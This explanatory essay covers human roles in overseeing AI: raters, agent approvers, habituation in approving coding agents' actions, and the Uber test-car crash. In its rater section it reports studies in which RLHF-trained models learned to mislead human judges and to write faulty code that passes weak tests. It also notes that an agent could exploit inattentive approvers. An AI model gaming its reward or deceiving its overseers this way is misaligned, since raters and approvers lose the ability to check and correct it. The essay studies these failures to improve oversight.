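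Suppose an assistant can sort a loan officer's queue with quick cases first, to clear the queue, or risky cases first, to prevent defaults. Sorting is worth 10 points if it matches her goal and nothing if it doesn't, and asking her first takes away 2 points. If the two goals are equally likely, sorting at once is worth 5 points on average and asking is worth 8, so the assistant should ask. But suppose it sees her open a risky file first, which she would do 90% of the time if she wanted to prevent defaults and 10% of the time if she wanted to clear the queue. The chance that she wants to prevent defaults rises to 90%. Putting risky cases first is then worth 9 points on average, more than asking, so the assistant no longer needs to ask.

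If the officer knows the assistant is watching, she may choose her first file to make her goal clear. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that in the best strategies for these games, the person acts partly to teach and the machine treats her actions as deliberate hints. Computing these strategies exactly is usually too slow for a machine in use, so the paper concentrates on problems where a single step can settle the machine's uncertainty, as in the queue example.

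Assistance games have also been hard to scale. Earlier studies mostly used small grid worlds and described the person's goal, such as collecting lemons or gemstones, with ten or fewer numbers. *AssistanceZero* works with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated games and gives efficient methods whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint plan would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problems that most theorists think are different turn out to be the same.

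In an assistance game, the lender cannot fix the goal in the training objective, and the assistant has a reason to accept correction. If the officer re-sorts the queue, the assistant learns something about what she wants. But it still needs an account of how people act on their goals, which is the same problem as finding h. If the officer opens files in order of arrival, her first choice reveals nothing about what she wants. An assistant that assumed otherwise would calculate that sorting is worth 9 when it is worth 5, and would skip a question it should have asked.

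These games also usually fix the person's goal at the start. An officer who works for a year with an assistant that puts quick cases first may come to care more about speed, and the assistant would then serve a goal it had helped create.

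## People who hold more than one role

An officer's goals and role can both shift during a year of working with an assistant. She may start by reading every recommendation and end by approving them unread. Other people hold two roles from their first day because their job title describes one and the system's design requires another. The three questions about deciding, training and reacting help identify the second role. Rating a chatbot's answers, supervising an AI agent and sitting behind the wheel of a self-driving test car are all hard to classify.

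### The judge whose verdicts train the model

A rater who compares two chatbot answers judges finished output, as an auditor does. Her verdicts also train the reward model, so she is a data source too. Developers usually treat her as a static data source, and her standards may stay the same while the answers she sees change. Training strengthens whatever features of an answer raters approve of, whether or not those features make it correct.

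Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot is right half the time, and raters approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, or 60% overall. The next version gets 70% approval. It may now be right 75% of the time, with the raters' approval rates for right and wrong answers unchanged. Or it may still be right half the time, with the raters now approving 60% of its wrong answers. The approval record is the same in both cases, so only someone who knows the right answers can tell them apart. The rater is like the lender in strategic classification, and the model is like the applicant, who may improve or may only look better.

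In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the second outcome. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using automatic stand-ins for human approval as the reward. They then asked people to judge answers from before and after this training, allowing three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

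| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Answers people misjudged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward learned from general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8%, then 48.2% |
| Stories, reward learned from ratings of this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, then 58.5% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, then 45.7% |

The share of correct answers barely rose. The programming reward shows how a model can learn to exploit gaps in people's checks. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, and it learned to write faulty programs that passed the kind of test people write.

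The size of these effects is in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text. The reward models were given none of the story, so they couldn't identify correct answers either. Training could therefore improve only persuasiveness. According to the critique, the original researchers regard the reward models' limited information as part of a realistic design.

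When Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story experiments with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the model no longer gamed the reward. When they cut the stories again, accuracy fell back to about chance but the gaming did not return, so the missing text alone doesn't explain the gaming. They did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming experiment. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and add that misleading behaviour has occurred in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

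Training can favour true answers only if the people or models judging the answers can check them. Raters therefore need the source text and enough time. Developers also need a second group, with no time limit, to check a random sample after each round of training. If raters' approval keeps rising but the second group doesn't find more correct answers, the ratings no longer measure what the developers want.

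### Five levels of supervising an agent

An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a language model, that can use tools to do things like run commands, edit files or browse the web. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by what the user still has to do. The last column of the table gives the closest of Hilgard's roles.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do | Nearest role |
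|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request or makes suggestions | Plan and run the whole task | Case reviewer |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edit the plan and take over any step | Case reviewer, unless the joint results train the agent |
| Consultant | Leads the work for long stretches | Give feedback, pause the agent and ask for changes | Case reviewer |
| Approver | Stops only if something blocks it or an action needs consent | Supply a password, agree or refuse | Fallback for blocked steps, case reviewer for the rest |
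| Observer | Does everything | Read the log and switch the agent off | Model auditor |

Feng and colleagues define "collaborator" by how the user and agent share the work, regardless of what the training improves, so the person they call a collaborator is often an auditor in Hilgard's sense.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is the designer's choice and separate from the agent's ability, since even a very capable agent can ask before each step. In practice the user changes the level too. Within an hour, a programmer may edit the agent's plan, advise it on which database to use, approve a dozen commands and then leave it running while she answers email. She has been a collaborator, consultant, approver and observer without changing any setting.

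People find it hard to say which of these roles they hold. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, put the five levels into a draft survey, but pilot participants found them difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a scale from close supervision to independent work. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure of their role and some misunderstood when they needed to take over.

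Programmers using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly set the goal and are left to check most of the method. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and about 20% of those on how to do it. These percentages are approximate because Claude classified the decisions. A typical session had four exchanges, and each instruction set off about ten actions by the agent.

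### How approval changes with experience

Claude Code asks users to approve each action unless they turn this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of exchanges compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic concludes that people change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

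That reading is plausible but generous. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, while others happened because the agent was slow or the person already had enough help. If the same share holds for experienced users, they supply context or a correction in about 3% of exchanges. The log also doesn't show how many exchanges needed correcting. The company, which sells the product, found less human involvement in harder tasks. When outside developers used its models, people had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones.

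People also report this themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 survey of software practitioners, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The paper also cites a 93% approval rate for requests among Claude Code users. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because careful and careless reviewers can have similar approval rates. If three requests in 100 are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. Someone who refuses 7% of requests at random approves 93%, but stops only about 7% of the harmful ones.

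People who are careful in one task may not be careful in another. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, without looking closely. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type this way, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be chance. An action can do damage that never appears in the code, such as deleting data or exposing a password, so a careful code reviewer may still miss it. Only 20% of respondents kept or checked a log of the agent's actions.

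Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavier users may hear of more problems and also approve more freely. The sample isn't representative, and the developers reported their own behavior.

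*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) directly tracked the behaviour of 400 people who each reviewed at least ten open-source code changes written by AI agents.

| | First half of each person's reviews | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Changes approved | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Typical wait for a review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Comments per review fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Over the same months, approval of changes written by people fell, so reviewers weren't becoming lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the best explanation, because people who had more trust in the agents would have kept inspecting as closely. But reviewers who inspect just as closely would also write fewer comments if they found fewer faults. The study didn't measure the code's quality,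 so its results can't distinguish better agents from tired reviewers.

One response is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions its models take for outside developers are irreversible. At that rate, a programmer running 40-action sessions would see about one irreversible action every three sessions, and could reasonably read requests that rare. But the software must identify which actions matter. Feng and colleagues list this among the open questions for agents that ask for approval, along with the risk that an agent with bad aims could exploit a bored approver. Reading a password file is reversible in that it changes nothing, yet 21% of the developers in the survey often approved reading secret or sensitive files without a close look.

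### The safety driver

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. Her role differed from that of a fallback, who gets a case after the machine declines it, because Uber's software did not decline this one in time.

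The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and lost track of her path with each change. It calculated that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms, so the warning reached the driver 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Drivers commonly need about a second and a half to react, so even a warning without the delay would have come too late.

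The test driver could have prevented the crash only by watching the road the whole time and judging the car's driving from moment to moment. That is a case reviewer's job, except that she had no list of cases and only a few seconds for each. People do this kind of watching badly, as Bainbridge pointed out decades earlier. The driver was also a data source, because test drives are partly meant to produce data for improving the software.

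The NTSB concluded that the driver had been looking at her phone and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people per car to one the previous autumn. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, and in 2020 they charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

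The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology and its owners, despite having had limited control over what happened. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, after which much of the public blame fell on the operators and pilots.

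The term fits the Uber driver only in part. She had a brake pedal, and the NTSB thought that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash. But the company chose the single driver, the delay and the thin supervision, which made inattention more likely and more deadly. Both can be at fault, but only the driver was criminally charged. Before a system goes into use, an organisation should settle who answers for its failures, separately from who makes the decisions. To do that fairly, it has to ask whether the person has the information, time and authority to prevent a failure. A programmer who approves an agent's commands all afternoon may have the authority to prevent one but seldom has the time.

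### Other ways to sort the same people

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts people by their relation to an AI system rather than by what training assumes about them, and one person can hold any combination of its six roles. Creators own or build the system. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make the decisions. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, data-subjects are the people whose records trained the system, and examiners investigate it.

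Separating operators from executors is useful. In the researchers' loan example, the staff who deal with applicants are operators, because senior employees have already settled how the model's output becomes a decision. A loan officer who only reads out the result is not a decision-maker, even if the lender says that a person makes the final choice. The boundary can still be unclear, and the researchers disagreed about whether a doctor or a patient is the executor when software suggests a treatment.

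Tomsett and colleagues show that what makes an explanation good depends on the person's role, and that people in different roles can have conflicting interests. For example, loan applicants may want to see a scoring rule that the lender would rather keep secret.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe several purposes a person in the loop may serve. Besides those described earlier, such as giving reasons and slowing a system down, the person may be there to correct errors, keep the system safe when it breaks, help users deal with it, show that somebody is in charge, or simply preserve a job for a human. The Uber driver's stated purpose was to keep the car safe, but she ended up serving mainly as someone to hold accountable. An employer who names the purpose in advance can test whether the person is able to serve it, which is harder with a vague requirement for "human oversight".

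Natarajan and colleagues ask whether the person or the AI is the one "in the loop". Errors arise differently in the two arrangements, they add, since a person in control can misread good output. The arrangements are often nested. Natarajan and colleagues consider the detection of harmful drug combinations suitable for automation, but general diagnosis a job for a doctor with AI support. They also say that a person should drive in dense city traffic with the AI assisting, the opposite of the arrangement in Uber's car. Asking who is in the loop would have raised that issue before the test began, whereas Hilgard's roles describe the driver's position only after somebody has chosen the arrangement.

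### People the five roles leave out

Hilgard's roles describe what a design assumes about the people involved, so they leave out the people who make those assumptions. Tomsett and colleagues include these people as creators. Labels for the driver don't convey how much the engineers who chose Uber's one-second delay influenced the crash. A developer who picks a reward or a cutoff often decides more cases than a reviewer does.

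People whom a system affects without scoring are also missing. Herzberg was not a user of the car, and was a subject only in that the software tried to classify her. A refused borrower's children, or the residents of a district where a program sends extra patrols, don't appear in the system's data as people it makes decisions about, so they have no prediction to appeal. An auditor who starts from the list of scored people will miss them, so she has to start from the consequences of the decisions.

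The classification also covers only what people do after someone has decided to build a system. It leaves out officials who permit a system, managers who buy it and members of the public who do not want it. Arizona's government, for example, had welcomed Uber's test cars, and the NTSB counted the state's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors in the crash. Green's proposal for public review before an agency adopts an algorithm would give at least some of these people a part in the decision.

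Software can now also fill several of these roles. Feng and colleagues define a user as a person or an AI that makes the first request, so one agent can be another's approver. The question about changing behaviour still applies to a software approver, but nobody can hold it responsible for a bad approval.

### Signs that a role has changed

The records that most systems already keep can show when someone's actual role has moved away from the one on paper.

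| Stated role | What the records show | Likely actual role |
|---|---|---|
| Rater, as a static data source | Approval rises each round but checked accuracy doesn't | A judge whom the model has learned to satisfy |
| Case reviewer | Approvals rise and comments fall as the workload grows | A signature on the machine's decisions |
| Approver of an agent's actions | Most sessions run on automatic approval | An observer |
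| Fallback | Warnings arrive later than a person can react | A full-time monitor |
| Decision-maker | She needs a manager's consent to depart from the output | An operator, in Tomsett's sense |
| Collaborator | Developers no longer train on her decisions | An auditor |

Most of these signs can have an innocent cause. Approvals may rise because the output has improved, and a programmer may turn on automatic approval only inside a sealed test environment where little can go wrong. A sign is therefore a reason to investigate, for example by having a second person judge a random sample of the approved cases from scratch.

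Suppose a reviewer approves 200 loan files in a seven-hour day, and a proper check takes ten minutes. She has time to check at most 42 properly, so however conscientious she is, she approved at least 158 without a proper check. The lender can hire more reviewers, send her fewer files, or admit that the model decides most of them. If it admits that, it should also stop naming her as the person responsible for the files she had no time to check.
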